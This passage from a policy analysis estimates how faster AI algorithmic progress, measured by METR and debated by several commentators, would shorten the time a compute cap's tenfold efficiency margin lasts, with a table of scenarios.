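A single jump is another possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump that came from a larger model would not shorten the time a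 compute margin lasts, but the faster progress afterwards might.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, but accepts that AI assistance contributed most. Compute growth had not accelerated, so a shortage of compute for research evidently didn't prevent the doubling. Davidson still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later. This matters under a cap because developers could keep using existing AI systems for research even if they could not train larger ones.

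### The effect on a tenfold margin

If the pace of algorithmic progress doubles, two years of progress happen in one. This squares the yearly efficiency factor, from 2.8 to about 7.8, and halves the time needed for a tenfold gain, from 2.2 years to 1.1. In the worked example, a cap signed on 1 January 2027 would lose its margin in mid-February 2028 instead of late March 2029.

The same division works for any starting estimate:

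| Years per tenfold at the old pace | 1.4 times the pace | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 (speedrun, fixed data) | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2.2 (text prediction) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 (Ho's best guess) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The bottom row is the least reliable. Ho made that guess in February 2026 and meant it to cover post-training, so it may already include part of the acceleration that METR measured, and doubling the pace would then count those gains twice. The 2.2-year estimate carries less of this risk because it comes from the pretraining of models released up to 2023. But METR's baseline starts in 2024 and includes gains from reinforcement learning, so applying its factor to the older estimate assumes that progress in pretraining methods has sped up as much as everything else.

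Whether the acceleration continues makes little difference to a tenfold margin. If the pace has already doubled and stays there, the margin lasts just over 13 months instead of 2.2 years. If the pace doubles again over each following year, the margin lasts about ten months. The difference is larger for a hundredfold margin, which would last 2.2 years at a constant doubled pace but only about 16 months if the pace kept doubling.
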